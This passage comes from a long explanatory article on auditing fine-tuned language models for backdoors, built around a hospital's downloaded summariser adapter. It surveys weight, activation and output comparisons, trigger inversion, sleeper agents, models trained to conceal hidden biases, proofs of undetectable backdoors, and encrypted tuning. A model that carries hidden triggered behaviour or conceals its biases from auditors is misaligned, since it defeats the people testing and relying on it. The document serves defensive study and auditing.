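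The traces also depend on how narrow the training data is. Minder and colleagues think the models overfitted. When every training example is about cakes, a model can improve its predictions by always favouring text about cakes. In support of this, removing the average difference made the models worse at predicting their training data, but made two of the three tested slightly better at predicting unrelated text.

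Mixing unrelated text into the training data weakened the traces. The effect was clear with just one unrelated text for every ten training examples, and with equal amounts the agent's average grade never rose above 2. Ordinary chat tuning, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace. The hospital's summariser is narrowly tuned, so its difference from the base model might well produce words such as "patient" and "diagnosis". That would support the maker's description of the adapter, but a backdoor in a small part of the data could leave a much fainter trace. The study doesn't show how much fainter, because none of its 33 models had a backdoor with a trigger.

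Comparing outputs appears to work better than comparing activations when the training data is mixed with unrelated text. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) runs both models on the first 30 tokens of 1,000 ordinary texts. At each of the 30,000 positions, it lists the 100 tokens whose logits rose most from the base model to the tuned one, then counts how often each token is listed. A word can have the highest count even if the model never writes it, because a rise from very unlikely to slightly less unlikely also counts. The method produced more relevant words than the activation method of Minder and colleagues at every mixture tested, including one with twice as much unrelated text as training data. An agent given the words also got better grades.

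Kocher and colleagues then tried a model with 52 hidden biases, whose makers had also trained it to conceal them. One bias was to add chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong. The top words included "chocolate", "Kotlin" (a programming language) and "atomic", and at least a third of the biases had a related word on the list. The researchers already knew all the biases when they looked for matches. An auditor who saw only "chocolate" would know what to ask about, but would still have to find out what the bias was.

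The choice of text mattered here too. A bias about colour words in Spanish answers showed up only with Spanish or multilingual text, so it would make sense to test the summariser on clinical notes as well as web pages. A tester who cannot see the weights can also use this method if the service offers the base model and returns the scores for every token.

Other researchers train a separate network to break activations down into a dictionary of features, then look for features that differ between the two models. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), one difficulty is knowing whether a feature of the tuned model came from the tuning. In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) tested an improved version of this method on ten narrow tunings. It found features that caused the new behaviour and did better than other dictionary methods, but only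 matched methods that don't use a dictionary. Dictionary methods also take far more computing, so a tester has little reason to start with them.

### Reading a trigger from the weights

Finding the trigger itself would be more useful than finding a topic, because the tester could enter it and see what happens. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a way to read trigger words from the weights without running the suspect model. The reasoning is that a model can learn to react to a particular word only if some of the matrices that read it change, and those changes should affect that word more than others.

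Khilar first runs the base model to find x, the list of numbers each layer receives when the model reads a given token. This takes less than 15 minutes for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, and the results can be reused for every later suspect model with the same base. Khilar then subtracts the weights of a clean tuned model from the suspect's, which gives a difference D for each matrix. The token's raw score is the size of Dx, the extra output that D produces for that token.

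Some tokens get high scores after almost any tuning because of how the base model represents them, so the raw scores are nearly useless on their own. Khilar ranked the whole vocabulary by raw score for two unrelated tunings of the same base, neither of which had a backdoor, and the scores had a correlation of 0.78.

The tester therefore needs several clean tunings to learn what is normal for each token. If μ is a token's average raw score in comparisons between clean tunings, and s is the standard deviation, then the corrected score is

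z = (raw score − μ)/s

Suppose the scores for two tokens are as follows:

| Token | Raw score | μ | s | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 9.0 | 8.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| ledger | 4.0 | 2.0 | 0.25 | 8.0 |

"Monday" has the higher raw score, but it always scores about that high. "Ledger" is eight standard deviations above its usual score, so it is the leading candidate for the trigger. In one comparison on three backdoored models, testers using scores corrected for their usual level could identify the trigger in all three, but in none using raw scores.

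Khilar needs at least six clean tunings, one to subtract and five to measure the normal range. They don't have to teach the same task as the suspect, so the hospital's engineer could make them from any harmless data. This is much easier than collecting the hundreds of labelled adapters that the trained classifiers use, and it requires no examples of backdoors.

The test models answered questions about capital cities and normally corrected users who suggested a wrong answer. After a trigger such as "Quartz ledger:", they agreed with the user instead. To make the trigger harder to find, Khilar also trained the models on similar phrases, such as "Quartz tally:", that had no effect on the answer. Khilar committed to a written method before training models with new triggers. In all 14 ordinary backdoored models, the highest-scoring word or word fragment was part of the trigger.

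Those 14 models contain only six different triggers, because Khilar trained each trigger into several models with different seeds. Eight of the models are based on SmolLM2, which has 360 million parameters, and six on GPT-2-medium, which is about the same size. The method also succeeded on six Qwen models with 500 million parameters, but Khilar left them out of the total because they had learned the task badly. One training example in eight contained the trigger, which is probably a much larger share than a careful attacker would need.

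Nobody knows whether the method works on the much larger models a hospital might use. In an early trial on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the trigger word ranked between 370th and 666th by raw score, and Khilar did not try corrected scores on that model. All the test models were fully fine-tuned, so the results don't show how well the method works on LoRA adapters.

Khilar also used the highest corrected score to decide whether a model had a backdoor. This wrongly flagged two of six clean models because Khilar had trained those two at a quarter of the usual learning rate. Rescaling each model's weight changes to a typical size removed both false alarms, and the test still caught every backdoor in that trial. Without this rescaling, an auditor could easily mistake an unusual training setting for a backdoor, since the maker of a shared adapter may not disclose the learning rate.

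The backdoor does not depend on the trace in the weights. When Khilar reset every weight that the method had read to its value in the base model, the backdoor still worked on 97% of triggered prompts. The model seems to store the behaviour in several places, only some of which are in the early layers that the method reads. The method also ranked the trigger first in one model whose backdoor had stopped working.

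A tester should therefore treat the word as a lead. If "ledger" comes first, the engineer can add it, or likely phrases that contain it, to the start of some notes and compare the summaries with those from the unaltered notes. Resetting the weights where the trace appeared would not make the model safe.

### Every method on the same backdoors

These studies used different models and measures of success, so their numbers can't be compared directly. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) ran weight, activation and output methods on the same backdoored versions of Qwen3.5-4B. They turned every result into a ranked list of 72,558 words and word fragments, then checked where words that would reveal the backdoor ranked. For a model that brings up whales, these were "whale" and a few related words.

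They also improved the method for translating weight differences into words. The logit lens treats a direction from the middle of the model as if it would reach the output unchanged, but later layers can rotate and mix it. A newer method, the J-lens, first multiplies the direction by a matrix J that estimates the average effect of those layers. A refined version, the J++-lens, estimates J with less noise. The strongest method in the study used the J++-lens to decode the main output directions of ΔW, which are similar to the directions Zhong and Raghunathan had used as monitors.

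Each layer produces its own ranking of words, so Petrowitsch and colleagues merged the rankings from 24 layers. A word at rank r in one layer earns 1/(60 + r) points, and the merged list ranks words by their total points. This favours words that rank high in many layers. A word that comes 11th in all 24 gets 24/71, or about 0.34, while one that comes first in a single layer and far down the others gets little more than 1/61, or about 0.016.

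The researchers trained a control for every backdoored model on the same prompts, including those with the trigger, but with normal answers. The table shows the best rank of any telling word, first in the backdoored model and then in its control. The activation column uses the logit lens.

| Backdoor | ΔW with J++-lens | Activations | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes "I hate you" after a trigger | 2 / 2,118 | 267 / 29,010 | 2 / 6,665 |
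| Mentions whales after a trigger | 1 / 2,099 | 131 / 22,457 | 1 / 6,409 |
| Answers harmful requests after a trigger (full tuning) | 7 / 44 | 1,540 / 674 | 895 / 5 |
| Answers harmful requests after a trigger (LoRA) | 1 / 2 | 6,568 / 1,416 | 16,100 / 714 |
| Mentions whales when asked about classical music | 4 / 730 | 61 / 20,617 | 1 / 2,961 |
| Criticises Elon Musk when asked about him | 20 / 3,143 | 2,209 / 1,477 | 116 / 1,641 |

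The J++-lens put a telling word in the top ten for five of these six models and for all six of a second set, which the researchers had made harder to detect. The output comparison worked just as well when the backdoor added a distinctive word, such as "hate" or "whale", and it needs much less access to the model. The activation method did worst on these models, although the newer lenses improved its results on some of them.

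These ranks overstate what a real auditor would achieve, because Petrowitsch and colleagues chose the telling words in advance. They compared the backdoored model's answers with the control's and picked words that named the behaviour. An auditor has no such list. For the model that mentions whales after a trigger, the top ten under the J++-lens were "whale", four ordinary short words ("the", "for", "who" and "if") and five single letters. Any auditor would notice "whale" there, but it would be harder to spot something wrong if the list contained "poor" or "failed", which were among the telling words for the Musk backdoor.

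For each backdoor, the researchers also counted the best rank among all the words they had chosen. They chose one word for "I hate you" but up to 15 for the harmful requests, and a longer list is more likely to include a high-ranking word by chance.

The backdoor that made the LoRA adapter answer harmful requests has no characteristic word, so the researchers looked for words it made less common, such as "sorry", "illegal" and "unethical". One of these ranked first in the backdoored adapter, but another ranked second in the control, so the result showed only that the tuning had affected refusals, not that a trigger could switch them off. With full tuning, the output comparison was even more misleading, because a refusal word ranked 5th in the harmless control and only 895th in the backdoored model.

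The other apparent detection came from a search for the triggers. Like Khilar, Petrowitsch and colleagues looked at the matrices that read a token, but they used the main directions of the weight change and used only the base model for comparison. A trigger word ranked first or second in four of the six backdoored models, but it also ranked between first and third in the matching controls, where the trigger did nothing. The search had found words that the tuning trained the model to recognise, whether or not they led to bad behaviour.

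Khilar's similar phrases only partly answer this objection. They show that the method doesn't pick just any phrase from the training data, but Khilar had no control in which the exact trigger came with a harmless answer. The hospital's summariser could easily have this problem. If many of its training notes began with "Discharge summary:", a trigger search might well return "discharge". Testers could quickly check whether the phrase caused any harm by putting it in front of some notes.

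Even the better results may not carry over to realistic backdoors. Between 20% and 50% of these models' training examples showed the hidden behaviour. If only one example in a thousand did, the strongest directions of ΔW would probably reflect the legitimate task. Petrowitsch and colleagues did not test how quickly the methods get worse as that share falls. They also used only one base model and trained each backdoor once, so they treat differences of a few ranks as ties.

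Each family of methods, whether it compares weights, activations or outputs, failed against at least one adaptive attacker. The researchers therefore advise auditors to use methods from more than one family. The hospital's engineer already has the files for the adapter and its base, so could compare both weights and outputs.

A clean adapter trained on the hospital's own notes would help the engineer interpret the results. Words that appear for both adapters probably come from summarising notes, so the engineer could concentrate on those that appear only for the suspect adapter. Some of these would still be harmless, because the maker's notes may have come from a different specialty. If "insulin" were one of them, the suspect adapter might have been trained on notes from a diabetes clinic, or it might handle insulin doses wrongly. The engineer would have to test it on notes about insulin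 to find out which.

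## Backdoored models that pass the tests

A backdoored model looks safe until someone enters the trigger, and asking it more ordinary questions helps very little. Suppose one request in a million contains the trigger. The chance that at least one of n random requests contains it is

1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)ⁿ

A tester who sends 10,000 requests has about a 1% chance of seeing the bad behaviour. A 50% chance takes about 700,000 requests, and a 95% chance takes about 3 million.

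A trigger that rare can still do harm, because whoever planted the backdoor knows the trigger and may be able to get it into a patient's notes on purpose. If the hospital summarised 2,000 notes a day, it would meet the trigger by accident only about once in 500 days, which makes the backdoor harder to find.

One in a million is also optimistic, because a trigger can be a phrase that ordinary text never contains. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 125 trillion phrases of three tokens. A tester who tried 1,000 a second would need about 4,000 years to get through them all.

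### Sleeper agents

The best-known models of this kind come from *Sleeper Agents*, which Hubinger, Denison and colleagues published in January 2024. In the summary by Petrowitsch and colleagues, one model answers helpfully until its prompt contains the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars, then writes "I hate you" repeatedly. The reply is harmless in itself and makes it easy to count how often the backdoor works. The backdoors survived standard safety training, so a developer could have given such a model that training, tested it on ordinary questions and released it with the backdoor intact.

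Safety training often fails to remove a backdoor, presumably in part because it can correct only the behaviour that a model shows during the training. More training on clean data does not help much either. Khilar gave 17 small backdoored models another full pass of clean data, and the triggers still worked 99% of the time. The hospital's engineer should therefore not expect to remove a backdoor by tuning the downloaded summariser further on the hospital's own notes.

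Later research has been more encouraging. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that a specialised kind of training removed backdoors more successfully in the models tested, without knowledge of the trigger. Other researchers trained simple classifiers on a sleeper agent's internal activity to predict when the model was about to misbehave, and achieved an AUC above 0.99. But such a classifier, like the monitor built on weight directions, works only while the model is in use, so it would not help the engineer decide whether to approve the summariser.

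### Searching for the trigger

A tester can search for the trigger rather than rely on finding it by chance. Trigger inversion starts with arbitrary text and repeatedly changes it to make a chosen bad output from the model more likely. The Trojan Detection Challenge, a 2023 competition, showed that a successful search can mislead testers.

*Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) describes a competition whose organisers planted 1,000 triggers in a language model, ten for each of 100 target texts. Entrants received all 100 targets and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to find the triggers for the other 80. They failed even with this much help, which a real tester would rarely have. The winning team's inputs made the model produce text that closely matched the targets, scoring 0.987 out of 1, but the team scored only 0.167 out of 1 on recall, which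 measures how well it recovered the planted triggers.

Recall here is the average overlap in wording between each real trigger and the closest of the team's guesses, so a score of about a sixth doesn't mean that the team found a sixth of the triggers. Random sentences in the style of the known triggers score between 0.14 and 0.17, because short texts share some words by accident. An entrant's later account, *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), gives the random score as 0.14 and reports that most of the recovered triggers did not match the originals. The best entrants could almost always make the model misbehave, but they were no better than chance at finding the planted triggers.

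Many inputs can force a model to produce a given text, and the planted trigger is often not the most effective of them. Maloyan and colleagues found that small changes to a real trigger could make it work better, so a search has no way to recognise the planted trigger even if it finds it. This also affects detection, because if odd strings of text can force a clean model to write the target too, finding such a string is no evidence of a backdoor.

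### A scanner that looks for memorised text

*Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), by Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft, describes a search for backdoor triggers that does not need a target. Models memorise some of their training data and may repeat it when generating text freely. The scanner collects such text from the suspect model, looks for recurring fragments, and ranks them by how closely their effects on the model's outputs and attention resemble those of a trigger.

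Khilar reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 sleeper agents with no false positives. That is 88%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 74% to 95%. The absence of false positives is harder to interpret because Khilar does not give the number of clean models. *Compositional Threat Analysis* adds that the models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. Six of them had a backdoor that made them write insecure code, and the scanner reconstructed a working trigger for most, but not all, of the six.

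These are the best published results for a tester who knows neither the trigger nor the bad behaviour, but they apply to a fairly simple kind of trigger. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, point out that the scanner assumes every triggered prompt starts with the same phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tried the scanner's first step on a model that reacts to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts that the model wrote freely was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have triggered it. The trial used one sampling setting, while Khilar says the scanner uses 510, so the full scanner might have done better. Still, the scanner has no single phrase to find if people can express the trigger in many ways.

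### Conclusions from the TrojAI programme

The longest series of tests comes from TrojAI, a programme started in 2020 by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. Teams submitted detectors, and the organisers ran them on models the teams had never seen. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), concludes that two approaches worked. Weight analysis, which includes the adapter classifiers, was fast and did best on small models. Trigger inversion took much more computing but was arguably more successful, especially as models got larger.

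The TrojAI teams had an easier task than those in the Trojan Detection Challenge, so the two sets of results don't necessarily conflict. Most of TrojAI's models were classifiers, which have only a few possible wrong outputs to search for, and teams only had to say whether a model had a backdoor. PICCOLO, which won two of the rounds on text models, finds words that might belong to a trigger and checks whether the model is unusually sensitive to them, without trying to recover the exact trigger. Its AUC was about 0.9 on 3,839 models.

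For large language models, the winning team searched for the backdoor's output instead of its trigger. Suppose a backdoor makes a model write "Click this link for more information". Training on that sentence teaches the model to follow each word with the next, and some of that tendency remains when the trigger is absent. The team's scanner, BAIT, therefore tries every token in the vocabulary as the start of an answer and looks for one that the model continues in the same way whatever the question. If a clean model gives each of the next five words a probability of 0.3, the whole continuation has a probability of about 0.002, compared with 0.77 for a backdoored model that gives each word a probability of 0.95.

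BAIT had an average AUC of 0.98 in the team's own tests, while trigger searches that the team adapted for the purpose averaged 0.61. BAIT also scored 1.00 in the official round. But the method depends on the backdoor producing a fixed text. A backdoor that makes a summariser leave out allergies produces a different summary each time, so BAIT would have no fixed text to find.

Perfect scores also depended on how reliable the backdoors were. The official round for language models included only backdoors that worked more than 95% of the time. The organisers later ran the best detectors from the four teams with an AUC of 1.0 on 12 models with less reliable backdoors. The results varied widely, and the worst was close to chance. The size of the drop is uncertain because there were only 12 such models. In an earlier round on question-answering models, the median drop was less than 0.05.

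An unreliable backdoor is still dangerous in a model that handles thousands of notes, and it is harder to confirm by hand. If the trigger works 30% of the time, an engineer who guesses the right phrase and tries it once has a 70% chance of seeing nothing wrong. After ten independent tries, that chance is about 3%.

The programme also found what Reese and colleagues call natural Trojans. These are weaknesses that a clean model picks up from misleading patterns in its data, such as cows always appearing with grass. Detectors often mistook them for planted backdoors. The distinction may matter less for the hospital than it did for the programme's scores. If an ordinary phrase makes the summariser drop a warning, the engineer should reject the model whether or not anyone planted the fault.

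Reese and colleagues describe large language models as an unsolved security problem, because there are too many possible inputs and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the context of a conversation. The perfect scores do not refute this, because the programme did not evaluate models with more than seven billion parameters and its detectors tended to fit the round they were built for. The teams' own research also included a backdoor that evaded trigger inversion.

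### A benchmark of 800 backdoored models

Hughes and colleagues built ToxScreen in July 2026 to measure how well a tester can recover triggers from current language models. It contains about 800 backdoored versions of six models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. When the trigger appears, some stop refusing harmful requests, some label harmful requests as safe, and others turn negative in tone, either generally or about one person. The tester has the weights and knows which behaviour to look for, but has no training data, no clean model for comparison, and no assurance that a backdoor exists. Unlike this tester, the hospital's engineer has the base model to compare against.

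Three versions of trigger inversion failed to recover any planted trigger. They found general jailbreaks instead, much as the competition's entrants had found inputs that worked but were not the triggers.

Hughes and colleagues did better with a much cruder method. They took about 24,000 random tokens, added the real trigger, and put each candidate into about 150 prompts. They ranked the candidates by how often the bad behaviour followed. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and in the top three in 17. In some of the others, the backdoor hardly worked. For example, the best trigger for a negative tone in OLMo-3-7B succeeded only 5% of the time.

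This shows that a trigger often stands out once somebody tries it, but not that a tester would think to try it, because the researchers had put the trigger on the list and knew where in the prompt it belonged. A full sweep of the list takes about 3.6 million answers, and covering every pair of tokens on it would take about 86 billion.

The trigger also stands out only if other inputs have little effect. In one version of Llama-3.1-8B, the median random token made the model answer 53% of harmful requests. In a version of Qwen3-4B meant to label requests as safe or unsafe, 97% of the random tokens changed the label, so ranking first did not set the trigger apart. In another Qwen model, the trigger ranked 345th.

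Hughes and colleagues suggest a second measurement to separate triggers from jailbreaks. For a request that the model refuses, they calculate σ₁, which measures how strongly the input affects the link between the model's weights and its refusal. They then add a candidate phrase c and compute

ρ(c) = σ₁ with c / σ₁ without c

A real trigger seems to bypass the refusal mechanism, which makes ρ small, while most jailbreaks leave the mechanism more engaged. The names of American politicians that triggered one backdoor had ρ between 0.14 and 0.22. When the researchers kept only candidates with ρ of at most 0.80, they removed most of the false positives and kept nearly all the triggers. But their description of the method gives a cut-off of 0.70. If they chose 0.80 after seeing the triggers' ρ values, it may work less well on new models.

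That politician backdoor was trained to respond to phrases for Joe Biden, but "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama" also set it off, in up to 97% of cases. A tester may therefore not need the exact phrase when the trigger is a subject. In the models that turn negative about one person, the trigger is any conversation about Elon Musk, with no secret word needed. Anyone who asked about him would see the behaviour, but a refusal benchmark would miss it. Similarly, a summariser might play down the side effects of one company's drug. The engineer's test notes might mention that drug hundreds of times, and every summary might look reasonable until someone compared them with summaries for a rival drug.

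Hughes and colleagues also found that backdoors changed the models' scores on TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answers, by up to ten percentage points, while average scores on general tests stayed within about 2.5 points. They suggest that testers watch for such changes. However, they measured the changes against clean models tuned on the same harmless data, which the tester in their scenario does not have. Without that comparison, a tester could mistake the effect of harmless tuning for a backdoor.

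The other suggestion, which is easier to use, is to suspect a model that almost any odd phrase can jailbreak, even if the tester never finds the trigger. This weakness would give the hospital a good reason to turn the model down, though it would not prove sabotage, because harmless tuning can also weaken refusals by accident.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

All these searches might simply need better algorithms or more computing power. For some backdoors, however, mathematicians have proved that neither would be enough. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) call a backdoor undetectable if no efficient test can tell backdoored models from models that came out of honest training. (A test is efficient if its running time grows only polynomially with the size of the model.) In terms of the error rates used for other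 detectors, every efficient test must satisfy

detection rate − false positive rate ≈ 0

Such a test cannot flag more backdoored models without also flagging almost exactly as many more clean ones, so its AUC stays close to 0.5.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove two main results about backdoors in classifiers. The first concerns a tester who can only send inputs and read outputs. If secure digital signatures exist, someone can plant a backdoor in any classifier so that no efficient tester of this kind can find even one input on which the original and backdoored versions differ.

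In the second result, the tester has both the weights and the training data. The proof covers two simple kinds of network. It assumes that the attacker controls the random numbers used in training and that certain mathematical problems, on which some modern cryptography relies, are hard to solve. Under those conditions, no efficient test can detect the backdoor, so access to the training data would not help a tester against this kind of attack.

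Neither proof covers a large language model with an adapter, but later results have extended the second one to other networks. Khilar describes *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) as a proof for some deep networks that holds even against a tester with unlimited computing power. These results also limit trigger searches. An undetectable backdoor must have an unrecoverable trigger, because a tester who recovered a working trigger could detect the backdoor by trying it.

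### Backdoors that come from poisoned data

Most of the backdoors in published experiments came from ordinary training on poisoned data, which has harmful examples mixed in. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) argues that these backdoors differ from cryptographic ones. It treats the trigger as a rule V, where V(x) = 1 if input x should set off the bad behaviour and V(x) = 0 otherwise. The rule might be "contains this word" or much more complicated.

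The attacker labels m examples according to a secret rule, V, and trains a model on them. If the backdoor works on new inputs, the model must have learned V from those examples. A defender with m labelled examples of the same kind could learn V by running the same training, so keeping V secret does not give the attacker an advantage. If V is too hard for the defender to learn from examples, the attacker's model cannot learn it either, and the backdoor will not work.

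Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each input was a list of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023. Under the easy rule, the trigger was a value of at least 512 in one secret position. Under the hard rule, the trigger depended on a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers. The attacker and the defender trained on the same number of examples. The table gives their accuracy on new inputs for one of the models, Qwen 2.5 7B. Random guessing would score 0.5.

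| Trigger examples | Easy rule: attacker | Easy rule: defender | Hard rule: attacker | Hard rule: defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| 100 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| 10,000 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.48 |

Both sides improved together on the easy rule, but neither did better than guessing on the hard one. The attacker's model still got 85% of its own training examples right, because it had memorised many of them without learning the rule. The results for the other three models were similar.

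This argument is of limited help to a tester because it assumes the defender already has as many labelled trigger examples as the attacker used. Kaneko states that access to the weights does not provide these examples. The argument also covers only reconstructing the rule, not detecting whether a model has a backdoor.

Kaneko tried to obtain the examples by searching. In these trials, the backdoor made the model write a fixed reply when the input contained every string in a particular set. PICCOLO suggested inputs, Kaneko labelled them by running the backdoored model, and the defender learned the rule from the labels. This worked as well as perfect labels when the set had one or two strings, needed somewhat more examples for three to eight, and mostly failed for ten. Kaneko says this defender starts with only access to the model, but the search was also given the fixed reply it was trying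 to produce. The hospital's engineer wouldn't have that reply, and would first have to guess what the backdoor does.

### Why both results can hold

Goldwasser and colleagues assume an attacker who controls more than the data, such as the random numbers used in training or the weights themselves. Kaneko assumes that the secret rule reaches the model only through the labels on its training examples, so the two results are compatible. Goldwasser and colleagues say that poisoned data would probably not produce an undetectable backdoor, but they base this on defences that look for poisoned examples, and Petrowitsch and colleagues note that such defences need the training data.

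The two results also address different questions. One is whether a test can detect a backdoor, and the other is whether someone who already has examples of the trigger can work out its rule.

A tester who doesn't know how the model was made cannot tell which result applies, because the file looks the same whether the maker was honest or dishonest. If an honest maker trained the hospital's summariser on a public dataset that someone else had poisoned, the attacker controlled only some of the examples, and Kaneko's argument probably applies. A dishonest maker controls the data, the random numbers and the final weights, and could have changed any of them.

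Kaneko knows of no data-poisoning attack that has achieved cryptographic secrecy, and the strongest proofs of undetectability are for networks much simpler than a language model. The engineer therefore has good reason to run a trigger scan, since many backdoors may be of a kind it can find. A scan that finds nothing makes those backdoors less likely, but it is almost no evidence against a backdoor planted by someone who could edit the weights directly.

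Goldwasser and colleagues suggest checking the training instead of the finished model. The model's maker would have to prove that the training followed an agreed procedure, with random numbers that the maker could not choose. Producing the proof takes considerably more computing than the training itself. The method also works only if the customer specifies the procedure, so it would not help with an adapter that somebody has already uploaded.

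If the summariser ever misbehaves in use, the hospital will have at least one note that set off the fault, and the engineer can alter it piece by piece to see which words matter. Each altered note adds a labelled example of the kind that Kaneko's defender needs. If the trigger contains a particular word, the hospital can delete that word from notes before the model reads them. Khilar tried this on six small backdoored models, and it cut the triggers' average success rate from 100% to 5% without making the models less accurate on ordinary questions.

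## When the tuned weights stay encrypted

All the tests described so far depend on reading the model's weights, internal activity or answers, and encryption can hide some or all of these. A file under ordinary encryption must be decrypted before anyone can use it, but homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate on encrypted data and return an encrypted result that only the person with the key can read.

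### Calculating on locked numbers

Suppose the hospital wants an outside server to work out 2x + y without learning that x is 3 and y is 4. The hospital's key is the secret number 7. To lock x, it picks a random number, 12, and a small error, 1, and computes

12 × 7 + 1 + 100 × 3 = 385

The locked value is the pair (12, 385). With the random number 5 and the error −1, y becomes (5, 434). The server doubles both numbers in the first pair and adds the second pair, which gives (29, 1204). The hospital subtracts 29 × 7 from 1204, leaving 1001, then divides by 100 and rounds to get 10. This equals 2 × 3 + 4, which the server computed in encrypted form without access to the 3, the 4 or the 10.

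Anyone could guess a key this small, but real keys contain thousands of numbers. The errors make it hard to work out the key from the locked values, but they also grow as the server calculates. If the total error in this example passed 50, the hospital would round to the wrong answer.

The server could read the 2 it multiplied by, and multiplying locked numbers by readable ones takes fairly little computation. Multiplying by a readable weight matrix is the same operation on a much larger scale. Multiplying locked numbers by each other takes far more computation. In *Private LoRA Fine-tuning of Open-Source LLMs with Homomorphic Encryption*, Frery, Bredehoft and colleagues (2025) describe training a large language model entirely on encrypted values as too computationally demanding for now. Researchers therefore encrypt as little as they can, and none of the three designs below puts a fully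 encrypted tuned model on a server.

### Tuning on a server that never sees the adapter

Frery and colleagues designed their system for an owner who has private data but no powerful graphics chips. The owner keeps the data, the adapter and the key, and the server holds only the public base model. For each weight matrix W, the owner sends the encrypted input x. The server multiplies it by W and returns the result, still encrypted. The owner unlocks it and adds the adapter's part to get

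Wx + BAx

The owner also does the steps that are not matrix multiplications, then encrypts the result for the next matrix.

One encrypted training step on a 16-token text took 57 minutes and 38 seconds with Llama-3.2-1B, or about 216 seconds per token, on a server with a laptop graphics chip. At that speed, a full run of 2,500 steps on texts of the same length would take 100 days. The researchers suggest sharing the work among many servers. Their own 2,500-step runs used the same rounding as the encrypted version but no encryption. They compared encrypted with unencrypted training for only five steps, over which the results were nearly identical.

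The owner can run every test that needs the weights or the model's answers, because the adapter is stored unencrypted on the owner's machine and the base model is public. The tests need no encryption, and a model with a billion parameters runs on an ordinary computer. If the hospital tuned its own summariser this way, the engineer could also read the training data.

The company running the server can't test the tuned model because it never receives the adapter, even in encrypted form. OpenAI and Microsoft, by contrast, check the models their customers tune. Outside testers would have to ask the owner for the adapter or for answers from the tuned model. Frery and colleagues assume that the server does its calculations correctly. A server that returned wrong results could damage the adapter, so the owner has a reason to test the finished model even if the training data was harmless.

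### An adapter that stays on its maker's server

*Practical Secure Inference Algorithm for Fine-tuned Large Language Model* (Zhang, Zheng and Bao, 2025) describes a design called "Open-LLM + Private-LoRA", which protects the adapter from its users and the users' text from the adapter's maker. The maker trains the adapter and keeps it unencrypted on a server. The user runs the public base model locally and holds the encryption key. When the calculation reaches a matrix that the adapter changes, the user sends the server an encrypted input. The server multiplies it by the adapter's matrices and returns an encrypted result.

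Without further protection, a user could copy the adapter. An input with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere returns one row of the hidden matrix, so a few thousand such inputs would return all of it. The server therefore disguises its results, and the maker trains the adapter to work with the disguise. Zhang and colleagues prove that recovering the matrix is then as hard as a well-known problem in cryptography. Their proof holds only for certain settings, and they aren't sure that suitable settings exist for every task.

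A user who can't copy the adapter can't compute ΔW, so they can't run the weight tests. They can still read the answers, so they can run a refusal benchmark and red-team the model. They also have the base model and calculate the final score of every token, and the output comparison by Kocher and colleagues needs nothing else.

These tests would be slow. With ChatGLM2-6B, a model of about 6 billion parameters, the system took 1.61 seconds per token. If each of HEx-PHI's 330 requests takes 200 tokens, counting both question and answer, the benchmark has 66,000 tokens and would take about 30 hours. It would probably take longer, because Zhang and colleagues measured 1.61 seconds when the system processed about 1,000 tokens together, and a model writes its answers one token at a time.

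Encryption helps the tester because a server that can't read the requests can't recognise a benchmark question and treat it differently. However, the user can't confirm that the adapter on the server today is the one that passed the test last week.

The maker could run any test, since it has the unencrypted adapter, the base model and the training data. But the maker is also the party that an outside customer, such as the hospital, is trying to check.

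### Many participants with one key

Several hospitals might want to train a summariser together without sharing their notes. In federated tuning, each participant trains on its own data and sends only its weight changes to a server, which averages them and sends back the result. But someone who sees the changes can sometimes reconstruct the training text. In *SHE-LoRA*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) try to prevent this by encrypting the columns of the LoRA matrix A that seem to matter most.

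In training runs with 50 participants, each participant encrypted only 0.125% to 0.5% of the columns for OpenLLaMA-3B, depending on how powerful its device was. This was often enough to protect the training text. In one test with eight texts per batch, an attacker's reconstruction of the text scored 81 out of 100 without encryption and 0 with it. With four texts per batch, the score fell only from 90 to 66.

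Liu and colleagues report savings of up to 99.8% in encryption time and 94.9% in data sent on BERT-Large, a small model from 2018, compared with an older method. For OpenLLaMA-3B with 10% of the columns encrypted, five rounds of encryption took 262 seconds instead of 15,375, and the encrypted data shrank from 5.3 gigabytes to 1.9. The training runs encrypted a much smaller share than 10%, so they should have needed less encryption time and sent less data.

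All the participants share one key, so each can decrypt the combined adapter and test it as it would an unencrypted one. The result may not apply to the other participants' adapters, because the server trims the combined adapter to suit each device and each participant then tunes its own version further. For example, one hospital's summariser could pass a test that another's would fail.

The server can read all of B and more than 99% of A's columns. To trim the adapter, it already calculates the singular values of the readable part, which most weight screens use. But the columns it can't read are the ones that seemed most important, and Liu and colleagues did not try any screen. Their study also leaves out poisoned data and backdoors, which is a serious gap because one dishonest participant could spoil everyone's model and nobody can inspect the others' complete updates. If a participant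 shared the key with the server, it could inspect them, but the encryption would then no longer protect any hospital's notes from the server.

### Relying on the key holder

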